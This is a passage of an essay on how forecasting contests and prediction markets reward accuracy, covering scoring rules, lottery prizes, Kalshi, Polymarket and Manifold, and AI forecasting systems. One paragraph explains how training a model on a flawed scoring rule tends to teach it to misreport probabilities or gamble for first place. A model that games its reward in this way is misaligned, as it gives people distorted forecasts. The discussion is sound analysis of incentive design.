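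Visible forecasts also make copying easy. Suppose two people have forecast 40% and 80% on benchmark B, and a newcomer who knows nothing about it enters the average, 60%. If the answer is Yes, the newcomer's Brier score is 0.16 and the other two average 0.20. If it is No, the figures are 0.36 and 0.40. The newcomer beats their average score by 0.04 either way. Sempere and Lawsen show that this works whenever the others disagree and the site compares people with the average of everyone's scores. If the site compares them with the score of the combined forecast instead, copying earns zero. Copying also does some harm, because people who put little thought into a forecast tend not to update it, and their old entries make the crowd's forecast slower to reflect news.

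Organisers have tried to reward sharing by paying for useful comments, as RAND did, or by paying a whole group according to the accuracy of its joint forecast, which gives every member a reason to inform the others. Lichtendahl and Winkler designed joint scoring rules for the same purpose and proved that honesty remains the best strategy under them. However, when a group is paid together, each member gets only a share of the benefit from their own research.

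### Awarding a single prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine who wins a contest, honesty can't always be strictly better for a forecaster than every false report. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, but there are only finitely many possible winners, so some false reports must do just as well as the true one. They propose picking the winner by lottery instead, with better odds for more accurate forecasters.

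Setting each person's chance of winning by dividing their score by the total brings back the incentive to misreport. Suppose two people both believe the chance of Yes is 80%, and each person's chance of winning is proportional to 1 minus their Brier score. If one reports 80%, the other does best by reporting about 70%, because both score low if the answer is No, and a small lead in points then adds more to the chance of winning. Contests that divide a prize pool in proportion to points have a similar flaw, though it should be smaller when the total covers many independent questions.

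Witkowski and colleagues instead adapt an idea from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who paid each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average of the others' scores. The resulting mechanism is called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting. For one question with n entrants, it works as follows:

1. Give each person a score from 0 to 1 under a proper rule, such as 1 minus the Brier score.
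2. Start everyone with a chance of 1/n.
3. Add 1/n times the difference between the person's score and the average score of the others.
4. Draw the winner using these chances, which always add up to 1.

Take three people who forecast 90%, 70% and 50% on benchmark B. If the best score wins, the 70% forecaster has no chance, because the 90% forecaster wins on Yes and the 50% forecaster wins on No. ELF gives these chances:

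| Forecast | Chance of winning if Yes | Chance of winning if No |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38.7% | 18.7% |
| 70% | 34.7% | 34.7% |
| 50% | 26.7% | 46.7% |

Suppose the middle forecaster believes the probability is 70% and considers exaggerating to 95%. If the best score wins, exaggerating would raise her chance of winning from zero to 70%. Under ELF, it would lower her chance from 34.7% to 32.6%.

With several questions, ELF averages each person's chances of winning across all of them. Honesty remains the best strategy however closely the questions are related. Disliking risk doesn't change this, as with any lottery for one fixed prize. ELF would therefore remove Dana's reason to gamble. It also gives more accurate forecasters a higher chance of winning.

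The drawback is that skill hardly affects the result. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. If the prize is $10,000, improving from Ann's accuracy to Ben's across the whole contest raises expected winnings by about $9. In the earlier example, which paid $100 per point of Brier score, the same improvement earned that much on a single question. Free entry is also a problem, because every account starts with an equal chance, so someone who secretly enters twice nearly doubles their chance of winning.

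A second mechanism, I-ELF (independent ELF), rewards skill more strongly. The organiser runs a separate ELF lottery for each question and awards the winner one point, and the person with the most points takes the prize. As the number of independent questions grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%. Forecasters do best by reporting honestly, provided that learning the answer to one question wouldn't change their beliefs about the other questions or about how well rivals have done on them.

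AI questions break that condition. If a model clears benchmark B in March, a sensible forecaster will raise the odds for similar benchmarks. A point can then be worth more in some futures than in others. For example, a forecaster may expect an optimistic rival to win easily if AI advances quickly that year. Only the points she wins in a slow year are then likely to matter, so she has a reason to report lower probabilities than she believes. I-ELF is also no longer guaranteed to find the best forecaster, since extra questions may add little new evidence.

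Even when questions are independent, I-ELF needs an enormous number of them to guarantee a winner close to the best. Frongillo and colleagues calculated how many, and proposed a lottery that needs fewer. In their lottery, a person's chance of winning is proportional to e^(η × total score), where the organiser picks η. A small η keeps forecasters approximately honest, and a larger one rewards skill more. Suppose the organiser wants to be 95% sure that the winner's expected score is within 0.1 of the best, which is slightly more than the gap between Ann and Ben. For 3,000 entrants, about as many as in the 2025 Astral Codex Ten contest, their formulas give about 19 million questions for I-ELF and 230,000 for the new lottery. These figures are for the worst case, and a real contest might need far fewer questions, but AI tournaments have dozens at most.

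In a contest of realistic length, the organiser has to choose between honest forecasts and a meaningful reward for skill. To guarantee that forecasts stay within five percentage points of what people believe, η must be no more than 0.0125. Ben would then be only 12% more likely than Ann to win over 100 questions, and about three times as likely over 1,000. The guarantee also assumes that the questions are independent, so it doesn't cover most sets of AI milestones.

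Organisers rarely use any of these methods, according to Monroe and colleagues. Cultivate Labs is an exception. Its developer said it had tried lottery-style rewards, which "seemed somewhat helpful". He also advised against concentrating rewards at the top. For organisers who want to reward skill more strongly, Monroe and colleagues suggest a compromise of dropping the low scorers and running the Frongillo lottery among the rest. They think this would allow a higher η, because closely matched forecasters have less reason to misreport.

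## Why can a busy forecasting platform tell us little about AI?

In a prediction market, someone who buys a contract for less than it is worth can expect to gain, however well other traders do. But her gain comes from whoever sold her the contract. A market therefore needs people who are willing to lose money, and most of them would rather bet on sport than on AI.

### Why an offer to trade is a warning

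Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that people who trade only on information, and who know this about each other, won't trade at all. This is called the no-trade theorem. Their example is easy to adapt to benchmark B. Suppose the leading developer could be in any of five situations:

| Situation | Chance of this situation | Chance of Yes if so |
|---|---|---|
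| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Erin and Frank both know these figures, and each also has a source. Erin's source tells her only whether the situation is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or "5". Frank's tells him whether it is "1", "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". The real situation is 3, so Erin hears "3 or 4" and puts the chance of Yes at 67%, while Frank hears "2 or 3" and puts it at 33%. If she bets a dollar on Yes against his dollar on No, each expects to gain 33 cents.

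Each should reconsider after asking why the other is willing to bet. Frank would refuse in situation 1, where Yes is 80% likely. So if Erin hears "1 or 2" and Frank still agrees, the situation must be 2, where Yes is only 25% likely, and she should refuse. She should also refuse when she hears "5". Frank can work this out, so if he hears "4 or 5" and Erin agrees, he knows the situation is 4, where Yes is 75% likely, and he should refuse too. Both would accept only in situation 3, where Yes is exactly 50% likely. Neither can expect to gain there, so a small fee or a slight dislike of risk is enough to stop the bet.

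The theorem assumes that traders all reason this carefully, know that the others do, agree on what the evidence means, and have no need for insurance. Real markets fall short of this, but the closer they come to it, the less people trade. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) quotes Milgrom and Stokey asking, at the end of their paper, why traders would bother to gather information if they can't profit from it.

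### Who loses, and on what

Markets get around the problem by attracting noise traders, who bet for fun, out of overconfidence, or to insure themselves against a loss. Wolfers and Zitzewitz argue in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (2006) that most prediction markets struggle to find enough of them. A simplified version of their model shows why noise traders matter. A market maker, who always offers to buy and sell, knows only that benchmark B has a 50% chance of Yes. Some traders know the answer, and the others buy or sell at random. To break even, the market maker has to charge buyers more than 50 cents and pay sellers less.

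| Share of traders who know the answer | Price to buy | Price to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 cents | 45 cents |
| 50% | 75 cents | 25 cents |
| 100% | $1 | nothing |

In the first row, 90 of every 100 traders are noise traders, who lose an average of 5 cents each. Their combined loss of $4.50 goes to the other ten, who gain 45 cents each. In the last row, nobody can gain by trading. A real market can break down well before that point. A wide gap between the two prices drives casual traders away, which raises the share of informed traders and widens the gap further.

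Money on the large exchanges flows from many people to a few. According to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported by Moneywise, 0.1% of Polymarket accounts took 67% of the profits, and more than 1.1 million of the 1.6 million accounts studied were unprofitable. Some of the winners were probably lucky, but the figures fit a market in which many casual traders lose money to a small group of skilled ones.

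Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) divides traders into savers, gamblers and "sharps" (people who try to profit from better analysis). Savers stay away because prediction markets only move money between traders, minus fees, whereas shares and bonds tend to grow. Gamblers like quick results. In late March 2024, people had bet £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a minor tennis match already under way. Even in the 2020 US presidential election, 42% of the trading happened in the week before the vote.

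Sharps go to the markets where gamblers bet, because the possible profit depends on the size of the market. A 1% advantage in a $1 billion market is worth $10 million, twice as much as a 10% advantage in a $50 million market. Gamblers have little reason to bet on a year-long question about benchmark B, so few sharps have reason to study it.

The Works in Progress essay also predicted that these markets would stay unpopular without subsidies, which soon proved wrong. Around August 2026, The Defiant's *Two Prediction Markets Shut Down Hours Apart* counted $14.87 billion of trading in 30 days, 93% of it on Kalshi and Polymarket. But Hanania, in *Prediction Markets Need Prestige*, thinks the boom supports some of the essay's larger points. The exchanges grew mainly by offering bets that gamblers already liked.

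### What people trade on Kalshi and Polymarket

In 2026, Asterisk published a study of all of the roughly 194,000 markets on the two exchanges from January 2024 to early March 2026, plus a sample of older Kalshi markets. Its analyst first removed categories judged never useful, such as sport, cryptocurrency prices, celebrities and weather, which left 13,500 markets. AI tools then sorted these by whether they could help someone monitor risks, interpret news, plan for new policies, hold leaders to their claims, or learn something new. Only 6,797 markets passed, or 3.5% of the original number.

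Trading was just as lopsided. The study found that Kalshi relied heavily on sport, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80% of Polymarket's volume. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put sport alone at 81% on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket in January 2026. It also noted a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week, but no good markets on either exchange for larger questions, such as whether scaling up current methods will lead to general AI.

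Asterisk found only dozens of AI markets, all about which laboratories would have the top models on certain dates, with about $25 million of trading in total. Markets on wars, disasters and other risks had $3.8 billion. The AI figure may be too low or cover a narrower set of questions than it seems to. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists $36 million of trading in December 2025 alone on Polymarket's monthly question about which company has the best model.

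More trading doesn't reliably make prices more accurate. Asterisk compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the eventual outcomes. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter markets, the relationship was not statistically significant. The analyst suggests that the busiest short markets may attract poorly informed traders, or that a few people may account for most of the money. The result for long markets doesn't show that trading caused the accuracy, since popular questions may also be easier to forecast.

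The accuracy of the useful markets improved until early 2025 and has slipped slightly since, though not by a statistically significant amount. Questions change from year to year, so a harder set could hide some improvement.

The analyst has an interest in the conclusion. The analyst runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting and research, used the company's own tools to sort the markets, and predicts that people will turn to chatbots for forecasts instead of markets. Which markets count as "useful" is also a personal judgement. The analyst left out elections, for example, reasoning that polls already give good odds and few people would act on a small change in the odds. The trading volumes are easier to check and don't depend on that judgement.

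### What it takes to win "Best AI this week"

Kalshi's "best AI" contracts settle on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*, a Kalshi spokesman called the company's markets a "source of truth" on events including AI model progress. But according to Asterisk, AI experts don't consider Arena votes a credible measure, and a forecast for the coming week is too short-term to help anyone make a decision.

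Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the official terms for contracts on named models, bases the result on the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on one date. Arena lets models share first place when the votes don't clearly separate them, but Kalshi breaks these ties by score, so the model with the highest score wins, however small its lead. If the scores are also tied, the model with more votes wins, and if those are tied too, the model that came out earlier wins.

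On 24 November 2026, according to DeFi Rate, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points and its sister model Argon had 1,528. On Arena's scale, an 11-point lead means voters would prefer Carbon's answer to Argon's about 51.6% of the time. If the scores stayed the same until settlement, a Carbon contract would pay $1 and an Argon contract would pay nothing.

Other contracts use the same leaderboard but different rules. The table includes Kalshi's terms for a contract on companies, Kalshi's *TOPAI*, and Polymarket's rules for December 2026.

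| Contract | What must come first | When | In a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, named model | That exact model | 10 a.m. on one date | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Kalshi, company | Any of its models | 10 a.m. on any day before a date | Doesn't count as first |
| Polymarket, company | Any of its eligible models | Noon on one date | Higher score, then alphabetical order of company |

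A trader therefore has to know which models Kalshi has listed, whether a rival will release something that week, and whether Arena will rank it in time. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but none of the three models Kalshi listed came first, so all three settled as No. Every model Kalshi listed also settled as No in July and September, when Anthropic won on Polymarket. Someone who correctly predicted the leading company could still have lost money on Kalshi by choosing the wrong model.

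The trader also has to predict what voters will like. The contracts use Arena's rankings with "style control" switched off, so Arena doesn't adjust for features such as an answer's length and formatting. A model can gain votes by presenting its answers more attractively, without being able to do anything new.

Even if the votes measured capability perfectly, these contracts would show only who is ahead. The winner would stay the same if every developer's model became twice as capable overnight, but could change if one company gained two points and nobody else made any progress. Traders may also need to know little about progress to predict the winner. On Polymarket, Google won every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won in October, so someone who always bet on the previous month's winner would have been right 12 times out of 14.

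Weekly prices can be even less informative. *Best AI this week*, a similar contract listed by the brokerage Robinhood, showed Claude at 83 cents, ChatGPT at 18 and Grok at 16 about six days before a settlement in February 2026. Only one of them could win, yet the prices add up to $1.17, so they can't all be probabilities. Thin trading may be the reason. In June, Robinhood had Claude at 97 cents about six days before settlement, which added little to what readers could learn from the leaderboard.

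Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* calls Polymarket's AI questions too coarse to track technical progress and asks for contracts on particular benchmarks instead. Such contracts are hard to start. When there are few traders, each purchase moves the price and selling is expensive, so informed people stay away and the price remains unreliable. One remedy is for someone who wants the forecast to subsidize early trading.

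### What play money rewards

A play-money site can avoid the no-trade problem by giving points away. According to a comment in *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, free mana and subsidies let the average Manifold trader come out ahead before the site changed its rules in 2024. People could therefore expect to gain even when many other traders were well informed.

Users can also gain mana without insight. Suppose a researcher studies benchmark B for a week, decides that the chance is 70%, and buys 1,000 shares at 50%. Each share pays 1 mana if the answer is Yes, so she expects to gain 200 mana. Another user sees an announcement that makes the answer to a different question certain, and buys 1,000 shares at 90% before anyone else reacts. He gains 100 mana in a minute and can look for another announcement tomorrow. He would soon rank above her on a leaderboard sorted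 by profit. Real-money markets reward speed too.

Manifold's users also write the questions, and Manifold has told them that they can earn mana from "unique and engaging questions". Until 2024, it added up to 20 mana to a market's funds for each trader who joined, according to *Manifold exploring real cash prizes*. A question that attracted 100 traders could therefore gain up to 2,000 mana, even if nobody learned much from it. The person who asks a question usually settles it too, according to *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, although moderators can overrule unjustified decisions. For example, a co-founder announced his departure in April 2024 in akrolsmir's *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*, which is written as a question that he would settle according to his "subjective feeling in 2 years".

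The same freedom makes Manifold unusually good for AI questions. Kalshi and Polymarket choose which markets to offer and have little reason to list one that few people will bet on. On Manifold, anyone curious about a benchmark can start a market, so the site has prices for eighteen different values of METR's time horizon. People who create markets are rewarded mainly with attention, so technical questions depend on enthusiasts to write and trade on them.

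### Manifold's experiment with cash prizes

Mana had some real value from early on because users could donate it to charity, with a $500,000 grant funding the first donations. *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* (2024) reported that by April 2024, Manifold had issued roughly $1.2 million worth of mana and had $1.5 million in the bank. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) described the site's growth and revenue as unimpressive. Manifold's *Why pivot* admitted that the site "isn't working as a business" and expressed hope that real money would save it and attract a much larger audience.

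Once points can lead to cash, the company has to treat them as a debt. Manifold announced a rate of 1,000 mana to the dollar, stopped lending users mana against their investments, and ended the automatic 20 mana per trader. One user's gains then came almost entirely from other users' losses. Manifold made its prizes more valuable by cutting back the free points that encouraged people to trade.

According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, the company also created cash versions of only the markets it selected, and everything else stayed on mana. Participants had to prove their identity and be in the United States, which excluded many potential forecasters of AI.

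One of the cash markets concerned an AI benchmark score. A commenter on its page, Manifold's *Sweepstakes are here*, asked the company to add more liquidity. When Manifold closed the scheme in early 2025, it settled the cash version at a partial value and let the mana version continue, so traders who had bet cash were not paid according to the final result.

Manifold told its investors that sweepstakes had been a legally tested way around federal restrictions on election and sports markets, but that the law and the competition had since changed. The scheme lasted about six months, which was too short to show whether cash improved the site's AI forecasts. But it shows that an AI market can depend on a business model built around other kinds of betting.

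Points can evidently motivate a lot of work, but not all of it goes into forecasting. In June 2025, *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) reported that users had rebuilt structured loans and staged something like the 2008 financial crash in mana, the platform's play money.

### Does fun bring a crowd to serious questions?

Entertaining markets could still be worth having if they recruit people who later trade on serious questions. Google filled its 2005 internal prediction market with entertaining questions to get employees to join, and the Asterisk analyst did the same when setting up the company's current one. The analyst thinks Kalshi and Polymarket could develop similarly.

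Tradesports, an older exchange, provides some support. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that it attracted sports bettors and people who worked in finance, and that its contracts on economic numbers then drew about as much trading as successful markets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange. But Iowa limited each position to $500, so matching its volume did not take much trading. Volume on Tradesports also fell quickly as the subjects became more technical.

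So far, Asterisk's data show little sign of recruits moving on to serious questions. Trading in useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 US election and was about $466 million a month in early 2026, even though betting on sport, cryptocurrency and entertainment had grown enormously. The median useful market fell from $81,000 to $42,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it starts from an election peak, and two years may not be long enough for people's habits to change.

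PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Kalshi's AI trading was ten times as high in late 2025 as at the start of that year. But the new money seems to have gone mainly to bets on the race between companies. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists a market on how high the top score will go in 2026. That question is much closer to progress, though it relies on the same votes. When the page was copied, the market's total volume was $95,000, with $38 traded in the previous day. A trader with a 10% advantage on every dollar would have made $9,500. Even in its quietest month, Polymarket's question about which company leads drew about thirty times the $95,000 total.

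## Does money make forecasts more accurate than points or play money?

People who rely on Manifold or Metaculus for detailed questions about AI need to know how much accuracy those sites lose by using points instead of money.

Money could attract different people to the benchmark B question, make them study it harder, or change whose opinion counts most. The more accurate forecaster doesn't always have more money to bet. Suppose Gina has $9,000 and thinks the chance of Yes is 50%, while Hal has $1,000 and thinks it is 80%. If both bet to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the price settles at the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, which is 53%. If they swapped wealth, the price would be 77%.

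Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) argue in *Prediction Markets* that a trader on a play-money site can get rich only by forecasting well, whereas real wealth can come from luck or an inheritance. This overstates the case for play money, since Manifold's users have also earned mana by reacting quickly to news and asking popular questions.

### Real money against play money

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared two sites' forecasts of 208 American football games in autumn 2003. On TradeSports, people traded an average of $7,530 on each contract. On NewsFutures, about 100 people per game traded points, which the richest players could spend on a few real prizes in monthly auctions. Both sites' pre-game prices had a Brier score of 0.219. The two prices for a game usually differed by only a few percentage points, so a rough calculation suggests that the study would have detected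 a gap in Brier scores larger than about 0.006. When the researchers entered both sites in a forecasting contest with 1,947 people, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th after 14 weeks.

Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the result, but he recalls in the Jewish World Review that his co-author, Justin Wolfers, had bet a bottle of wine against him.

The study can't separate the effect of money from the effect of who takes part, because traders chose which site to use. It also provides little evidence on whether money makes traders work harder, because newspapers, television and bookmakers had already analysed every team. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues acknowledge that traders mainly had to weigh up opinions. Benchmark B gets no such coverage, so traders would have to do the research themselves, and cash might matter more.

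Some evidence from outside sport supports this. According to Luckner (2007), in *Prediction Markets*, Rosenbloom and Notz compared the same two sites in 2006 and agreed about football, but found TradeSports significantly more accurate on other events. *Real-Money Vs. Play-Money Forecasting Accuracy In Online Prediction Markets* (Deimer and Poblete, 2010) also found real money significantly more accurate when both kinds of market covered the same events. Without accounting for differences between events, play money appeared slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing Manifold's overall record with Polymarket's could be just as misleading, because the two sites cover different questions.

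Other results are less clear. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (2012) found no significant difference between real-money and play-money forecasts of box-office takings, but it covered only 19 films. *Incentives in prediction markets* (Wolk and Peeters) studied four markets on the 2008 US presidential election and found that real-money and play-money prices often failed to move together. This suggests that traders in the two kinds of market used different information or reacted at different speeds, but it doesn't show which prices were more accurate.

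### An experiment that changed the pay

Luckner compared three payment rules by splitting 60 students into three groups of 20. Each group traded on the last 20 matches of the 2006 football World Cup. Every match had three contracts, one for a win by each team and one for a draw, and the correct contract was worth 100 points. Students earned an average of €50 each in all three groups.

| How the group was paid | Matches in which the highest-priced outcome happened | Average price of the outcome that happened | Correlation between prices and results |
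|---|---|---|---|
| €50 each | 35% | 41 | 0.34 |
| In proportion to the final value of each account | 20% | 27 | 0.19 |
| €500, €300 and €200 for the top three | 45% | 52 | 0.84 |

Luckner had expected payment in proportion to winnings to work best, because every trade would then affect a student's income. But the favourites in the group paid this way won less often than a random choice among the three outcomes would have. The group's prices were also far too low. The prices of the three contracts for a match should add up to about 100 points, as they did in the other groups, but in this group the total averaged 53.

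Luckner's main explanation is that these students were afraid to lose money they already regarded as theirs. But this fear can't be the full explanation, because anyone who bought all three contracts at those prices was certain to profit. Perhaps few students were looking for such opportunities, or few contracts were on offer. Luckner suspects the group would hardly have traded without the weekly minimum he required.

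The experiment comes closer than the website comparisons to isolating the effect of pay, because all the traders were students at the same university. But it was very small, with only one group for each payment rule. The best group picked nine winners and the worst picked four, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Luckner warns against applying the result to public real-money markets, which attract people who like taking risks.

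The rank prizes succeeded even though such prizes encourage people to exaggerate. In a market, someone who bids too much for Yes trades against someone who asks too little, so the price can be reasonable even when both are gambling.

### Markets against scored polls

Instead of a market, an organiser can also run a prediction poll, asking people for probabilities, scoring them, and combining their answers. *Prediction Without Markets* describes the theoretical case against polls, which is that if they were more accurate than market prices, traders could profit by betting on the polls' answers, and would do so until the difference disappeared.

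In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people in IARPA's forecasting tournament to markets or polls covering 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But when poll forecasters worked in teams and the researchers combined their answers statistically, the polls beat the markets. Their advantage was largest early in long questions, when a forecast of an AI milestone would be most useful.

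The statistical method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the result away from 50%. A later version replaced the average forecast p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The value for ordinary teams, a = 1.5, raises an average forecast of 70% to 78%. The adjustment helps because each forecaster has only some of the evidence. If several people with different reasons all say 70%, their combined evidence supports a higher probability.

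Forecasters were assigned to groups at random, so differences between the people in each group can't explain the result. The experiment doesn't test money, though, because the markets used play money and good trading earned no cash. *Research summary prediction polling* adds that polls had an advantage in the comparison, since some poll forecasters worked in teams but no traders did. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the researchers removed the superforecasters from both sides, so superforecasters can't explain why the polls won.

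Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that combining traders' stated beliefs with market prices was significantly more accurate than using prices alone. This is further evidence that prices leave out some of what a poll could reveal. A trader on benchmark B may have a well-founded opinion but no points left to bet, or may not want to tie points up for a year. An organiser can learn more by also asking traders what they think.

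A newer study by Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi, *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, points the other way. In 2023 and 2024, they ran a market in which each trader received €10 and could keep what they had at the end. The average payout was about €11, and the best trader won €198. On similar questions, the market had a Brier score of 0.046, compared with 0.073 for the forecasts on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open.

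Nearly all of that advantage comes from eight of the 24 forecasts, six on Argentina's presidential election and two on the European Parliament election. On the other 16, the recalculated scores are practically tied, at 0.020 for the market and 0.019 for the polls. Strijbis and colleagues caution that the questions and deadlines didn't always match. The market and the polls also differed in their participants, payment and method of combining opinions, so the study can't show which of these differences mattered.

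### Choosing forecasters by their record

The choice of forecasters seems to matter more than any of these rules. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the last season of the IARPA tournament to compare ordinary forecasters with people who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. Some forecasters of each kind traded in a play-money market, and the rest answered polls in teams. The table gives Brier scores on 136 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2.

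| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Proven forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team polls | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Using proven forecasters reduced the error by about 21%. The difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant. The markets may have done better than in the 2017 study because they now had an automated market maker. In a separate randomised test, Atanasov and colleagues found that this kind of market was 14% more accurate than one where traders had to find each other.

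Proven forecasters' advantage came from separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't, much as Ben did better than Ann on the benchmark questions. They were no better calibrated than the others. Two teams of proven forecasters, with 24 to 28 people in total, were more accurate than the combined forecasts of several hundred ordinary participants.

The 21% may reflect motivation as well as skill, because proven forecasters worked alongside other strong forecasters and attended workshops with their travel paid. Most proven forecasters were also not randomly assigned to the market or the polls, so the comparison between the two methods is less reliable for them than for ordinary forecasters.

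Money played only a small part in this. Everyone who made at least 25 forecasts that season received a $250 gift certificate, regardless of accuracy, and returning participants got another $100. People could compete for a place on the leaderboard and an invitation to join the elite group, but the organisers didn't pay them according to their scores.

The organisers needed a lot of data to find these people because rankings correlated only weakly from one season to the next (0.38 for polls and 0.20 for markets). Polls are therefore better for ranking forecasters as a whole, perhaps because one large bet can decide a trader's season. But the top forecasters who had qualified through markets were later as accurate in polls as those who had qualified through polls.

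### Paying for time

An organiser who already knows a good forecaster can pay for an hour of research directly, which costs $50 in the earlier example. To make that hour worthwhile for the forecaster through a scoring reward, the organiser has to offer $20,000 per point of Brier score (on the 0 to 1 scale). If the reward is $20,000 × (1 − Brier score), someone who correctly forecasts a 70% chance collects an average of $15,800 for one question.

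A flat fee encourages effort only if forecasters expect their accuracy to affect whether they are hired again, because the organiser can't see how much research they do on each question. Publishing scores and asking for written reasons both help. Forecasters paid a flat fee also have less reason to exaggerate or hide information than people competing for one prize, unless the organiser rehires only the top-ranked forecaster.

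Good Judgment sells its superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, and Metaculus has its own group of professionals. The price limits how many questions they can answer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), having a human team research one difficult question takes several weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Forecasters also need a long time to build a record on AI questions, and those chosen for forecasting elections and wars may not be as good at forecasting benchmarks.

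The $35,000 Labor Automation tournament combines a prize pool with paid professionals. This makes sense when nobody knows in advance who understands the subject. The professionals ensure that every question gets some attention, including the dull ones, while the prizes may attract an economist or engineer the organiser wouldn't have thought to hire. But if the professionals are more accurate, that won't show that paying them improved their forecasts, because the organiser picked them for their skill.

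### Forecasters that don't need a prize

A prize can't make an AI system try harder, because its developer decides how much research it does and pays for the computing. In a test by Astral Codex Ten, FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 to answer a question about halving the rate of colds by 2040. It forecast 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but AI systems often share underlying models and news sources, so two of them can easily make the same mistake.

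Developers can also use a proper scoring rule to train a model. They give it thousands of questions whose answers came out after its training data ends, score its probabilities, and adjust it to improve its average score. The 25-cent gain from correcting 65% to 70% wouldn't persuade a person to spend an hour on research, but small gains like this add up over thousands of questions. The effects of flaws in the scoring rule add up too. Training on a daily average that stopped at an early Yes would tend to teach the model to say 75% when the right answer was 60%, and training it to win first place in a contest would tend to teach it to gamble.

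By mid-2026, the best AI forecasters were close to the best human ones. Metaculus rates both on a common scale. Astral Codex Ten combined its results with an estimate that specialised forecasting software helps as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. This put the best AIs at about 31 in July, compared with 36 for Metaculus's professionals. At the recent pace of 0.9 points a month, the AIs would catch up in about six months. The nine-month estimate was about nine months old, and several people in the field thought it was too low.

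In the spring Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. By July it ranked about 40th in the summer Cup, which shows how much luck affects a single contest. Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning that summer, shortly before the first AI victory in September. Preseen's system also beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest about finance.

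One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Even if true, this is better evidence of speed than of the ability to forecast benchmark B, because an AI can check hundreds of markets a week for small mistakes that no person would have time to find. The founder said he couldn't repeat it because the easy money was gone.

### Good Judgment's objections

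The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reported in early 2026 that superforecasters still led overall. On the "market questions", where lower scores are better, superforecasters scored 0.40 and the nearest AI scored 0.59. These results predate the AI win in the Metaculus Cup and many newer models. In an institute survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to pass the human score by 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

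Good Judgment argues that such a win would mean less than it seems. The human forecasts come from a single exercise, and the AIs answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where access to data helps more than judgement. The institute also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one could eventually pass the human score by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

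Good Judgment's objections are reasonable, although it sells the services that these systems threaten to replace. Its worry about repeated attempts also applies to the Metaculus Cup, because one bot is more likely to have a lucky season when more bots enter. Neither contest provides much evidence about forecasts of AI several years ahead, because few such questions have settled.

### What bots do to human prizes

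If 50 equally accurate people share $5,000, each gets $100. If 50 equally accurate bots join them, each share falls to $50, and the people have half as much financial incentive to do research. When there is one large prize, forecasters are also more tempted to exaggerate their forecasts as the number of competitors grows. Metaculus avoids some of this by having separate prizes for humans and bots.

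Separate prizes don't stop a person from paying $8 for an AI forecast and entering it as their own. That may improve the crowd's average, but the prize rewards people for buying a forecast that the organiser could have bought directly. In a contest open to bots, a developer could also enter one bot that assumes AI will advance quickly that year and another that assumes slow progress. One would be well placed whatever happened, so organisers need to limit each developer to one entry.

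## How does subsidising a market buy information?

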